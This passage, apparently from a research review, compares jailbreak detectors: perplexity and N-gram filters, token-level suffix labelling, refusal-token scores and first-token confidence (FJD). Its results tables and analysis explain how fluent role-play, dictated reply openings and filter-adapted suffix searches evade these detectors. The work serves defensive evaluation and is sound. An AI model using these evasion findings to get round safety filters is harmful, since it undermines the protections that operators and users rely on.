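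Later studies have kept the window but changed how they set the threshold. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a 10-token sliding window to model replies and sets the threshold to keep the false-positive rate within 5%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* studies indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model retrieves, such as an email. It sets the threshold using harmless emails. At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter caught 75% of the unreadable attack strings aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 69% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro.

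Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter. Against this attacker, a window of 10 did best on average with suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens.

### The two-feature classifier of Alon and Kamfonas

Alon and Kamfonas tested GPT-2 perplexity on a much wider range of harmless text. They collected about 175,000 benign prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension passages, science and logic questions, and instructions for finding Python code. About two thirds came from Tapir, a large set of instructions. The attacks were 1,407 machine-generated suffix prompts and 79 jailbreaks written by people for GPT-4, which together made up less than 1% of the data.

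Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all of those with a real suffix were above 200. But some benign prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks, and many of these benign prompts were very short. An attack prompt is always fairly long because it contains a whole request and a suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and the number of tokens. They used LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

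They measured performance by the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall, another name for TPR:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The F2 score equals 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP), where TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. A missed attack lowers the score about four times as much as a false alarm.

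| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2 without human-written jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best single threshold was 997, so 1,000 is a fair threshold for the simple filter in the comparison. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexities are similar to those of ordinary prose.

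We can work out the false-positive rate from the F2 score. With 355 attacks caught and 27 missed, a score of 94.2% implies only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 benign test prompts, far below the rates that Jain and colleagues measured. This rate may not hold in a real service, because the benign prompts came mostly from tidy datasets. Alon and Kamfonas wanted more data from real interactions. The overlap of requests between training and test data also made the task easier.

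### Where the false alarms come from

Very short prompts are a problem because the average covers few tokens, most with little context. In the conversations that Alon and Kamfonas used, one-word messages such as "Hi", "continue" and "thanks" had no perplexity. GPT-2 can't score the first token, so the average covers zero tokens and the software returns NaN, the code for an undefined number. Most programming languages treat any comparison with NaN as false, so these prompts would pass the filter without anyone noticing. They may also cause errors when a program calculates AUROC. It is safer to assign them the lowest possible score explicitly.

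A perplexity filter that scores each message on its own can wrongly flag one such as "continue", which is improbable at the start of a text but unremarkable after a long answer. Including the earlier conversation as context should reduce these false alarms, though it requires more computation if a separate model does the scoring.

Alon and Kamfonas also found high perplexities for short prompts that contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English web pages, so it gives low probabilities to tokens that a programmer or a speaker of Finnish would find ordinary. A newer scoring model trained on more languages and code should do better. But some harmless text, such as an access key, a serial number or the random part of a web address, is unpredictable for any model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* warns that code,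 web addresses and mathematics may cause many false alarms, and that one threshold and window size may not suit every topic.

Windows reduce dilution but raise the false-alarm rate on long prompts. If each 10-token block of harmless text independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 10-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but a 500-token prompt contains 50 blocks and has a 4.9% chance. The windowed filter therefore tends to flag long benign prompts, while the whole-prompt filter tends to flag short ones. Calibrating a windowed filter on one-line questions would greatly understate its false-alarm rate on a service where people paste in documents.

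### Why longer attacks have lower perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas plotted the machine-generated attacks by length and perplexity on logarithmic axes. The points formed a sloping band, with longer prompts having lower perplexity. This pattern might be a property of the attack that a classifier could exploit.

*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a blog post written as a course project, repeated the measurements and found a simpler explanation. With the same human-written jailbreaks, its GPT-2 perplexities were within about 0.2% of the originals. Its machine-generated attacks came from a different collection but showed the same band at similar lengths. The post then models each prompt as a request r followed by a suffix s, with t_r and t_s tokens:

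log PPL(r + s) ≈ (t_r · log PPL(r) + t_s · log PPL(s)) / (t_r + t_s)

This is the same calculation as in the dilution example. It assumes that the request has little effect on the probabilities of the suffix tokens, which is a big assumption, according to the post. The simulation used requests that averaged 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of 10, and suffixes of about 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. The simulated points fell almost exactly on the real ones.

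With those averages, the formula gives a perplexity of about 1,730 for a typical attack. With the same suffix, the perplexity is about 440 for a 30-token request and 55 for a 100-token request. Once the request is longer than about 20 tokens, the prompt falls below the threshold of 1,000. This helps explain why adding length as a feature improved the results. A perplexity of 440 is suspicious in a prompt of nearly 60 tokens but common in a three-token prompt, and the classifier could learn the difference.

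It also suggests that the improvement depends on the requests in the data being short. If someone put the same suffix after a pasted article, the prompt would be long and have a normal perplexity, so the classifier would be unlikely to flag it. In the blog post's longer examples, prompts with and without a suffix became hard to tell apart as they approached 1,000 tokens. A window that covers only the suffix doesn't have this weakness.

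### Finding the suffix token by token

A window has a fixed length, although a defender doesn't know how long the next suffix will be. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, avoid this by labelling every token as normal (c_i = 0) or adversarial (c_i = 1). They assume that normal tokens follow the probabilities of a language model, p_0, and that adversarial tokens come at random from the N printable tokens in the vocabulary, each with probability p_1 = 1/N. The method chooses the labels that minimize this cost:

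Σ −[(1 − c_i) · log p_0,i + c_i · log p_1,i] + λ · Σ |c_{i+1} − c_i| + μ · Σ c_i

The first sum measures how badly the labels fit the tokens. The term with λ penalises each change of label, which favours unbroken stretches over scattered single tokens. The term with μ makes the adversarial label more or less likely overall. Hu and colleagues use λ = 20 and μ = −1 by default.

Changing a token's label from normal to adversarial replaces its surprisal in the objective with log N + μ. This reduces the objective if the surprisal is above that level, but the total reduction across the stretch must also exceed the switching penalty. A suffix at the end of a prompt requires one switch, which adds a penalty of 20. If its tokens exceed the level by 2 nats on average, a 20-token suffix reduces the objective by 40 before the penalty, so the method marks it as adversarial. Eight such tokens reduce it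 by only 16, so the method labels them normal. A rare name or a typing error would therefore usually not be flagged.

With λ at zero, the method labels each token independently. With a very large λ, every token gets the same label, which depends only on the average surprisal of the whole prompt. At intermediate values, the length of a stretch with the same label depends on the data. There are 2^t possible labellings of t tokens, but dynamic programming finds the best one in a forward and a backward pass, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Hu and colleagues leave the first token out of the calculation because its lack of context often led to false alarms.

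A second version treats the cost function as a probability model and sums over all possible labellings to find the probability that each token is adversarial and the probability that the prompt contains any adversarial tokens. For one request about stealing from a charity, the probability of no adversarial tokens was 0.99997 without a suffix and about 10⁻²⁷ with one. This version is more useful as a baseline because it outputs a score that works with any threshold. Most of the probabilities will be very close to 0 or 1, so a program should store their logarithms to avoid rounding them into ties.

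Both versions separated 107 GCG prompts from 107 plain harmful requests without error with each of eight scoring models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B. With the smallest GPT-2 and default settings, the first version marked 98% of the suffix tokens, and 89% of the tokens it marked belonged to a suffix. Llama-2-7B, with λ and μ tuned for it, reached more than 99.7% on both measures. A larger model helped to locate the suffix but wasn't necessary for detecting these attacks.

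The test provides little evidence about false alarms. The 107 negatives were all short harmful requests in clear English, and even if they had been a random sample of normal traffic, zero errors would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3%. A prompt made up entirely of unfamiliar code or a language that GPT-2 handles badly could be harder, because the method can mark the whole text without incurring a switching penalty.

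The blog post on surprisal and entropy proposes another token-level measure that might reduce such errors. The measure takes the token's surprisal, subtracts the entropy of the model's prediction (the average surprisal the model expects), and divides the result by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. An unexpected token therefore scores lower where many continuations were plausible. In the post's examples, typical values were about −0.2 for request tokens and 0.5 for suffix tokens. The post doesn't test the measure as a detector on ordinary traffic.

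### Which version to include today

Windowed perplexity is the most important version to include in a new comparison because it handles long requests, needs no training and has few settings. Whole-prompt perplexity is worth including in an additional row because many papers still call it just "perplexity", and readers may otherwise not know which version they are looking at. In the 2026 test by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, which matched benign prompts to fluent attacks by perplexity, the whole-prompt version performed at chance, while the windowed version was clearly better.

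They used the protected model as the scorer and tried non-overlapping windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens. The best length was 1 token for two of the six models, 10 for three and 15 for the other. A length of 20 consistently did worse on their data, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini* found that 20 worked best, catching 81% of attack strings with no false alarms and about 90% at a 1% false-positive rate. The best length evidently depends on the attack and the scoring model.

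| Setting | Suggested choice |
| --- | --- |
| Scoring model | The protected model, with GPT-2 as a second scorer if the study covers several protected models |
| Tokens in the average | The user's tokens, with the system prompt and template as context |
| Window length | 10, and also the best of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 on validation data |
| Movement of the window | One token at a time |
| Score | Highest average surprisal in any window |
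| Prompt shorter than the window | Average over every token that has a prediction; lowest possible score if none has |
| Threshold | Chosen on benign calibration prompts for a stated false-positive rate |

A fixed window of 10 is worth reporting alongside the tuned one. Choosing the best length requires examples of attacks, so the tuned filter depends on jailbreak data. Choosing it on the test set also gives the baseline an unfair advantage. A fixed window avoids both problems, and the gap between the two results indicates how much the tuning matters.

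NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* describes two ready-made perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails, the company's software for adding safety checks to chatbots. Both use the larger model gpt2-large. One compares the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt with a threshold, set to 1,845.65 in the sample configuration. The other divides the prompt's length by its perplexity, with a threshold of 89.79. A long text with low perplexity has a high ratio, so this check targets wordy, fluent jailbreaks but could also flag a long, well-written document. Anyone using these checks as baselines should recalibrate both thresholds on their own benign prompts.

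The method of Hu and colleagues is worth adding if a new detector is meant to locate the attack within a prompt, or if suffixes vary widely in length. Their values of λ and μ are a reasonable starting point for GPT-2, but their search produced different values for almost every scoring model.

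## Why fluent attacks pass a perplexity filter

Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, not what the user is asking for. "How do I get into my own house without a key?" is harmless, but the same question about a neighbour's house may not be. If that change adds 2 nats to the total surprisal of a 12-token question, the average per token rises by 0.17 nats and the perplexity by about 18%, less than the usual difference between two harmless questions on different subjects. Putting the request inside a role-play or a persuasive argument only adds more ordinary prose to the average.

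### Overlapping scores

In an invented example, the average surprisals of three kinds of prompt follow bell curves. Benign prompts have a mean of 3.5 nats and a standard deviation of 0.8. Suffix attacks have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Fluent attacks have a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of only 0.4, because many of them share a template. The means correspond to perplexities of about 33, 1,100 and 27.

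| Perplexity threshold | Benign prompts flagged | Suffix attacks flagged | Fluent attacks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 213 | 1% | 99.7% | under 0.001% |
| 90 | 11% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 27 | 60% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | over 99.9% | 90% |

No threshold separates the fluent attacks from the benign prompts, because the attacks' curve lies inside the benign one. Flagging a band of scores doesn't help either, because the band from 2.5 to 4.1 nats contains 95% of the fluent attacks but also 67% of the benign prompts.

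*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured a similar overlap in a related problem, detecting documents that an attacker plants for a question-answering system to retrieve. In one set of general-knowledge passages, the genuine ones had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while the planted ones clustered around 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. Perplexity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.548, barely better than chance. In a collection of financial texts, the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine ones, and a filter for high perplexity missed them all.

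*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector over 3,000 records at five thresholds. The detector flagged nothing at any threshold, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. The paper attributes this to how the detector was deployed, not how it was designed, since it was built for a different kind of attack. All five thresholds were above every score in the data, so the results don't show how many false alarms a lower threshold would have caused.

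### An attacker who knows about the filter

In 2023 it was still unclear whether suffix attacks could avoid perplexity filters. Jain and colleagues added low perplexity to the objective of the GCG search and tested the modified attack on 100 requests from AdvBench, varying the weight on perplexity between runs.

When Jain and colleagues gave low perplexity a moderate weight in optimizing the suffixes, almost all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The request's ordinary text lowers the average perplexity of the whole prompt, so a fairly odd suffix can still pass that filter, but this helps much less against the windowed one. When they gave perplexity more weight, the attack's success rate fell below that of the same harmful requests with no suffix.

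The 20% figure depends on the length of the suffix. Across the lengths tested, 17% to 32% of the attacks passed a perplexity filter with a 10-token window, and 32% to 52% of the attacks got a harmful answer. If passing the filter and getting a harmful answer were independent, at most about 17% of the attacks would have done both.

Jain and colleagues found this encouraging compared with computer vision, where researchers had repeatedly broken detectors of manipulated images, sometimes without access to the detector's weights. An attacker can adjust an image's many pixel values by tiny amounts, so a search program can usually fool the classifier and the detector together. Text consists of separate tokens, which made it difficult for the search to defeat both the model and the filter. GCG also took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, so a defence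 that made the search require even more computation could be worthwhile. Jain and colleagues limited their conclusion to the search programs available at the time.

But the conflict they observed arises only for an attacker who starts with gibberish and has to make it less strange. Someone who writes a role-play, or has another model rephrase the request, starts with ordinary language and doesn't face this conflict. This is why Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed the human-written jailbreaks. Even for suffix attacks, the encouraging result didn't last, because later researchers used stronger search programs.

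### Perplexity scores on seven kinds of attack

Chen and colleagues used whole-prompt perplexity as a baseline for their first-token detector. Their benign prompts came from conversations with GPT-4, reasoning problems and language-comprehension tasks. They divided the hand-written attacks into those that exploit conflicts between the model's instruction-following training and its safety training, and those that use codes or formats that safety training rarely covered. The table gives the AUROC of perplexity on Llama-2-7B and the range over all the models they tested. The last column shows the result when low perplexity counts as suspicious instead.

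| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Range over models | Llama-2-7B, sign reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAC, a variant of GCG | 0.982 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.018 |
| GCG | 0.972 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.028 |
| AutoDAN | 0.817 | 0.70–0.82 | 0.183 |
| Hand-written, codes and formats | 0.685 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.315 |
| Hand-written, conflicting instructions | 0.533 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.467 |
| PAIR | 0.272 | 0.11–0.32 | 0.729 |
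| Cipher | 0.007 | 0.007–0.027 | 0.993 |

At the threshold Chen and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B, a perplexity filter caught 93% of the AutoDAN prompts but also flagged 30% of the benign ones. This suggests that AutoDAN's evolved templates still read a little oddly, but not oddly enough for perplexity to make a usable filter.

The hand-written attacks with conflicting instructions have an average AUROC of 0.533, which is close to chance, but the 13 templates behind that average range from 0.007 to 0.972. Perplexity ranks some of these templates above nearly all the benign prompts and others below nearly all of them. Encoding a request can also raise its perplexity. Requests in a simple letter-substitution code had an AUROC of 0.999.

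The AUROC of 0.007 for Cipher means that a random Cipher prompt had a higher perplexity than a random benign prompt in only 7 of every 1,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues describe this as detecting in reverse, and attribute it to the attack's fixed format with worked examples, which is easier to predict than their benign prompts. Because the Cipher prompts share most of their text, their scores probably lie close together, so the AUROC mainly reflects how the perplexity of that shared text compares with the benign prompts. A benign set with more standard forms and contracts, which are also predictable, might give a less extreme value.

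### Why reversing the sign afterwards is unfair

A detector with an AUROC of 0.007 separates the two classes almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign of its score doesn't solve the problem, because an operator doesn't know which attack a prompt contains before scoring it, so the same rule has to work for every prompt. As the table shows, reversing the sign would raise the AUROC for Cipher to 0.993 but lower it for GCG from 0.972 to 0.028.

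Perplexity has an average AUROC of 0.61 over the seven rows on Llama-2-7B, or 0.39 with the sign reversed. If we picked the better sign for each attack after seeing the results, the average would rise to 0.82 without any change to the detector. No AUROC could then fall below 0.5, so even random scores would appear better than chance.

A fair alternative is to flag both unusually high and low perplexities, with both thresholds fixed in advance on benign prompts. NVIDIA's check on the ratio of length to perplexity works similarly. But the two rules have to share one false-positive budget. If the budget is 1% and each rule gets half, the high-perplexity rule needs a higher threshold than it would alone. The low-perplexity rule would also tend to flag polished or repetitive writing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* warns that reversing the threshold would penalize the most reliable genuine documents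 in its financial collection.

### Comparing attacks under one fluency limit

Fluent attacks pass the filter, but it is hard to tell whether they are better attacks, because papers often report success rates for fluent and suffix attacks without imposing the same limits on both. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) set one limit on how unusual a prompt may be and adapted five attacks to it. This limit is part of their threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and is allowed to do.

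The researchers didn't use a neural network to measure perplexity. A limit based on the target model's own perplexity would mean something different for each target. It is also hard to tell why a network gives a piece of text a low probability, and networks can be fooled. Lastly, an attacker would have to run the network on every candidate prompt, so an attack might fail only because the researchers ran out of computing time.

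Their replacement counts sequences of N tokens, called N-grams, in a large collection of text. With N = 2, the probability of a token depends only on the token before it:

p(w_i | w_{i−1}) = C(w_{i−1}, w_i) / C(w_{i−1})

Here C is the number of times a token or pair of tokens occurs in the collection. If a token occurs 2 million times and a second token follows it 500 times, the probability of the second token after the first is 1 in 4,000. Boreiko and colleagues add 1 to each count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. They counted pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code. The filter then looks up these counts in a table, which doesn't require a graphics processor.

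The score is the highest perplexity of any 8-token window. Each window contains seven pairs of adjacent tokens, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverse probabilities. If all seven pairs had a probability of 1 in 4,000, the perplexity would be 4,000. Replacing one with an unseen pair, which has a probability of about 1 in 2 million, raises the perplexity to about 9,700. Two unseen pairs raise it to about 23,600, and three to about 57,000.

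The limit is 38,276, so in this example it takes three unseen pairs to trigger the filter. Boreiko and colleagues chose this value to pass 99.9% of 8-token stretches of real text, and it also passed about 99.9% of the prompts in a standard set of instructions. They call this a true-positive rate of 99.9% because natural text is their positive class, but for a jailbreak detector it is a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

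At that rate, 8-token windows caught all 95 GCG suffixes used to choose the settings, while 4-token windows missed 16% and 2-token windows missed more than half. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse because a larger share of the sequences in ordinary text never occur in the collection.

The false-positive rate holds only for text like that in the tests. The instructions averaged 30 tokens, and longer prompts have more chances to exceed the limit. The collection is also mostly English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, with no attack added, the filter rejected 0.3% of the English versions, 29% of the German ones and 69% of the Finnish ones. Because the filter doesn't detect harmfulness, it would probably reject harmless questions in those languages at similar rates.

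The comparison used the same 300 requests and ten open models. PRS is a random search for a suffix inside a fixed template, and BEAST builds its suffix from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The table gives the average share of requests for which each attack obtained a harmful answer.

| Attack | No filter | Original attack with the filter | Attack adapted to the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
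| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 1% for GCG is the mean of the ten models' results. The paper reports an average of 9%, which doesn't match the rows in its table.

The filter stopped the original PRS and GCG attacks almost completely and had little effect on PAIR and BEAST. But once adapted, PRS and GCG recovered most of their success and beat all three attacks designed to be fluent. An attack's usual perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how well it can do under a perplexity limit. Researchers had often dismissed high-perplexity attacks as impractical because they expected a filter to catch them.

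In the original PRS attacks on Llama-2-7B, 53.4% of the pairs never occurred in the collection, compared with 0.5% in the adapted attacks. The median perplexity of the suffixes, measured with Llama-2-7B, fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, which is still far above that of anything a person would normally write. A limit loose enough to pass 99.9% of real text also passes a lot of nonsense.

On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to a windowed neural filter that used the model's own perplexity. The attack's success rate was 62% with either this filter or the count-based one, down from 90% with no filter. Attacks needed a median of about seven times as much computation against the neural filter as with no filter, compared with one and a half times against the count-based filter.

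Jain and colleagues consider an attacker's computing budget a real constraint, so they see value in a defence that makes attacks need more computation. Boreiko and colleagues, however, argue that attacks needing a lot of computation create a false sense of security, because researchers may give up before the attack succeeds. They make the same criticism of the 2023 test, which found low success rates even on models without safety training. The later results support this criticism, since a stronger search found attacks that passed a windowed filter and worked on a safety-trained model. A sevenfold increase in computation may still deter a casual attacker.

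### What the filter is still good for

One reply is that a perplexity filter was never meant to catch every jailbreak, only to remove one attack family quickly and leave the rest to another detector. There is good evidence for this. Perplexity had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on GCG for all six models that Chen and colleagues tested, and the count-based filter reduced the average success of unmodified PRS attacks from 89% to zero. A perplexity check also adds little time. In a test on Llama-2, ordinary replies took 394 seconds in total, compared with 412 seconds with a perplexity check and 1,568 with SmoothLLM.

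A perplexity filter mainly protects against attackers who reuse published suffixes or run a standard search unchanged. The adapted attacks show that it protects much less against someone who prepares for it. Tightening the limit helps, but the filter then rejects more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the pass rate for real text from 99.9% to 95%, they struggled to get PRS above a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. A filter that rejects one in twenty ordinary texts would be hard to justify on a public service unless flagged prompts only went to a second check.

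The filter therefore still belongs in a comparison, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, from September 2026, includes both the whole-prompt and the windowed version. The filter's results need a separate row for each attack family, because it looks worthless on a test set with only fluent attacks and nearly perfect on one with only suffix attacks.

A new detector also has to beat perplexity on the attacks that perplexity detects well. Doing better on persuasion or role-play may only mean beating a baseline that performs at chance. On Vicuna-7B, Chen and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.863 on Cipher, compared with 0.027 for perplexity. On GCG, their method did worse than perplexity, with 0.725 compared with 0.986.

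## Building a detector from the first reply token

Qi and colleagues' experiment with forced refusals showed that safety training strongly affects the first few words of a reply. Much of this effect is therefore visible in the probabilities for the first reply token, before the model has written anything.

In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) built a detector called MULI from the logits for the first reply token, which they found differ between toxic and benign prompts. They trained a sparse logistic regression on these logits, which gives most tokens in the vocabulary a weight of zero. Toxic prompts are rare in real traffic, so they wanted a detector that catches them even when it may flag very few benign ones. MULI is designed to detect harmful intent, which is similar to detecting jailbreaks but not the same.

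Simpler detectors can use the same probabilities by computing a refusal score, which is the total probability of tokens that typically begin a refusal, or by taking the probability of the most likely token. A trained classifier can also use the second and later tokens of the reply.

### Scoring the refusal openings

Let R be a set of tokens that typically begin a refusal, and p(v | x) the probability that the reply to prompt x begins with token v. The refusal probability is

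r(x) = Σ p(v | x), summed over the tokens v in R

and its log-odds against every other opening are

s(x) = log( r(x) / (1 − r(x)) )

Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.62, "Sorry" 0.20 and "Unfortunately" 0.08. Then r is 0.90 and the log-odds are 2.2. The log-odds rise whenever r rises, so both versions rank prompts identically and have the same AUROC, and a comparison needs only one of them. The log-odds are more convenient because r is often very close to 0 or 1. An increase from 0.001 to 0.01 is barely visible on a plot of r but adds 2.3 to the log-odds.

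To choose the set of refusal tokens R, a developer can run the protected model on a few hundred plain harmful requests and as many benign prompts, then keep the first tokens that are common in refusals and rare in answers. This requires no jailbreak prompts. The list must be rebuilt for each model because tokenizers differ, and "Sorry", "sorry" and "Sorry" with a space in front may be three separate tokens.

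The token "I" causes the most trouble, since it begins both "I cannot help with that" and "I'd be happy to help". If a model often greets users in the second way, harmless prompts will have high refusal scores. One remedy is to score short phrases:

p("I cannot" | x) = p("I" | x) · p("cannot" | x, "I")

If "I" has a probability of 0.30 but "cannot" follows it only 2% of the time, the probability that the reply starts with "I cannot" is 0.006. Calculating this requires running the model for one more step for each ambiguous first token. Leaving "I" out of the list of refusal tokens takes less compute, but it would remove most of the signal on a model like Llama-2-7B.

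### When the attack works

A refusal score tends to miss the attacks that work. The table shows the problem with invented probabilities.

| Prompt | Model's reply | Refusal probability | Log-odds | Likeliest first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "How do I get into my own house without a key?" | Advice | 0.02 | −3.9 | "If", 0.85 |
| "How do I kill a stalled Python process?" | Advice | 0.08 | −2.4 | "To", 0.80 |
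| Plain harmful request | Refusal | 0.97 | 3.5 | "I", 0.95 |
| Request with a suffix | Refusal | 0.90 | 2.2 | "I", 0.62 |
| Request inside a role-play | Instructions | 0.04 | −3.2 | "Well", 0.45 |
| Request with a dictated opening for the reply | Instructions | 0.01 | −4.6 | "Sure", 0.97 |

A threshold of 0 flags the plain harmful request and the suffix attack, both of which the model refuses anyway. The two attacks that work score below the benign question about Python, so a threshold low enough to catch the role-play would also flag that question. The last attack scores below both benign prompts, so catching it would mean flagging both of them.

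Such a detector can still have a high TPR, because most attacks on a well-trained model fail. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran six kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no defence, and an average of 10% succeeded. A refusal score that flagged all the failures and none of the successes would have a TPR of 90% on those attacks but would not stop any harmful answers. It might still help an operator find people who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks.

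How bad this is in practice depends on how much refusal probability remains after a successful attack. An attack may succeed while a refusal still has a probability of 0.3, because the model only has to pick some other opening. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety-trained models often keep substantial probability on refusing even as they comply. If nearly all benign prompts on a service had refusal probabilities below 0.001, even the role-play in the table would stand out. How well the detector separates attacks from benign prompts depends on the benign prompts with the highest scores, which tend to be harmless questions that look harmful.

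### Confidence in the likeliest token

Chen and colleagues call their confidence-based method Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD). They suggest several reasons why a jailbreak might lower the model's confidence in its first token: the prompt may trigger tendencies both to comply and to refuse, it may be unlike anything in the training data, or the attack text may draw attention away from the rest of the input. In the invented table, low confidence detects the suffix attack and the role-play but misses the attack that dictates how the reply begins.

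FJD changes the measurement in two ways. It puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the user's prompt, and it divides the logits by a temperature τ before applying the softmax function:

P(x) = max over v of exp(z_v / τ) / Σ exp(z_u / τ)

Here z_v is the logit for token v as the first token of the reply to the instruction and prompt together. FJD flags the prompt if P falls below a threshold, so its score is 1 − P. The temperature affects only the score, not the model's reply.

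A higher temperature lowers every confidence, but by different amounts. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of logits for a three-token vocabulary.

| Logits | Confidence at τ = 1 | Confidence at τ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

At a temperature of 1 the model is more confident in the second case, and at 2 in the first. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the largest term shows why:

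P = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_u / τ))

The sum runs over the other tokens, and g_u is the gap between a token's logit and the highest one. The gaps are 1 and 9 in the first case, and 2 and 2 in the second. At a low temperature, the token with the smallest gap dominates the sum. As the temperature rises, tokens with larger gaps contribute more, so confidence falls further when many tokens have moderate gaps than when a single token has a small one. Chen and colleagues argue that jailbreaks tend to produce many moderate gaps. If so, a temperature above 1 would help.

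The best temperatures they found fit this only partly. They searched from 0 to 2 on training data that included attacks. With the instruction in place, the best value was between 1.24 and 1.98 for four of the six models, but 0.79 for Guanaco-13B and 0.35 for Vicuna-13B.

The model's confidence, P, can differ very little between a benign prompt and an attack. For one pair of prompts on Llama-2-7B at a temperature of 1, it was 0.9999777 for the benign prompt and 0.9999807 for the AutoDAN attack. At 1.25 the order reversed, with 0.9998197 for the benign prompt and 0.9998046 for the attack. Many programs run models with 16-bit numbers, which would round all four values to 1. The softmax calculation should therefore use at least 32-bit numbers, and storing log(P / (1 − P)) is safer than storing P.

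#### What the instruction does

The next table gives the AUROC with and without the prepended instruction. Both columns use a tuned temperature, so the first column does not quite reflect the model's raw confidence.

| Model | AutoDAN, no instruction | AutoDAN, FJD | GCG, no instruction | GCG, FJD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.890 | 0.921 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
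| Vicuna-7B | 0.171 | 0.796 | 0.030 | 0.725 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.047 | 0.937 | 0.520 | 0.783 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.708 | 0.895 | 0.964 | 0.952 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.632 | 0.712 |

On Llama-2, first-token confidence is a good detector of both attacks even without the instruction. On Vicuna-13B, its AUROC of 0.047 on AutoDAN means that the model was almost always more confident when replying to the attack than to a benign prompt. AutoDAN and GCG both search for prompts that make a fixed affirmative opening likely, and on a weakly defended model they evidently leave little uncertainty about the first token. The same attack therefore shifts confidence in opposite directions on the two models, and reversing the detector's sign for Vicuna after seeing the results would be as unfair as it is with perplexity.

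With the instruction, the AUROC on Vicuna-13B rises to 0.937. The instruction also accounts for nearly all the improvement on Vicuna-7B, where the AUROC on AutoDAN is 0.162 with neither change, 0.171 with the temperature alone, 0.786 with the instruction alone and 0.796 with both. Chen and colleagues explain that the model follows the instruction when the prompt is benign, which raises its confidence, but largely ignores it when a jailbreak takes up its attention. They support this with an attribution analysis, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the first token. On Vicuna-7B, the instruction contributed more for benign prompts than for jailbreaks.

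The choice of instruction matters less on a model where confidence already works. On Llama-2-7B, four alternative instructions, including "Let's think step by step.", gave AUROCs of 0.916 to 0.962 on AutoDAN and 0.940 to 0.977 on Cipher. The paper gives two values for Cipher without any instruction, 0.964 and 0.934, so it is hard to say whether the four instructions helped there.

The instruction also changes the replies. In a test on general instructions, with another model as judge, replies written with it won 19.6% of comparisons and replies written without it won 9.4%. That is a large change for a detector to make to a product, though Chen and colleagues read it as little impact or a slight improvement. An operator who doesn't want this change has to run the model a second time without the instruction, and FJD then loses the advantage of needing almost no extra computation.

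The detector also looks better by AUROC than it does at the reported threshold. At that threshold, it catches 95.4% of AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna-13B but flags 12.1% of benign ones. On Vicuna-7B, it catches 67.7% of AutoDAN prompts and flags 22.6% of benign ones.

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the written instruction with a learned one, a set of vectors trained to make confidence high on benign prompts and low on GCG and AutoDAN attacks. On Vicuna-7B this raised the AUROC on AutoDAN from 0.796 to 0.997, and on Cipher, which was not in the training data, from 0.863 to 0.931. The learned version needs attack data and the ability to feed vectors directly into the model, so a comparison should group it with the trained detectors.

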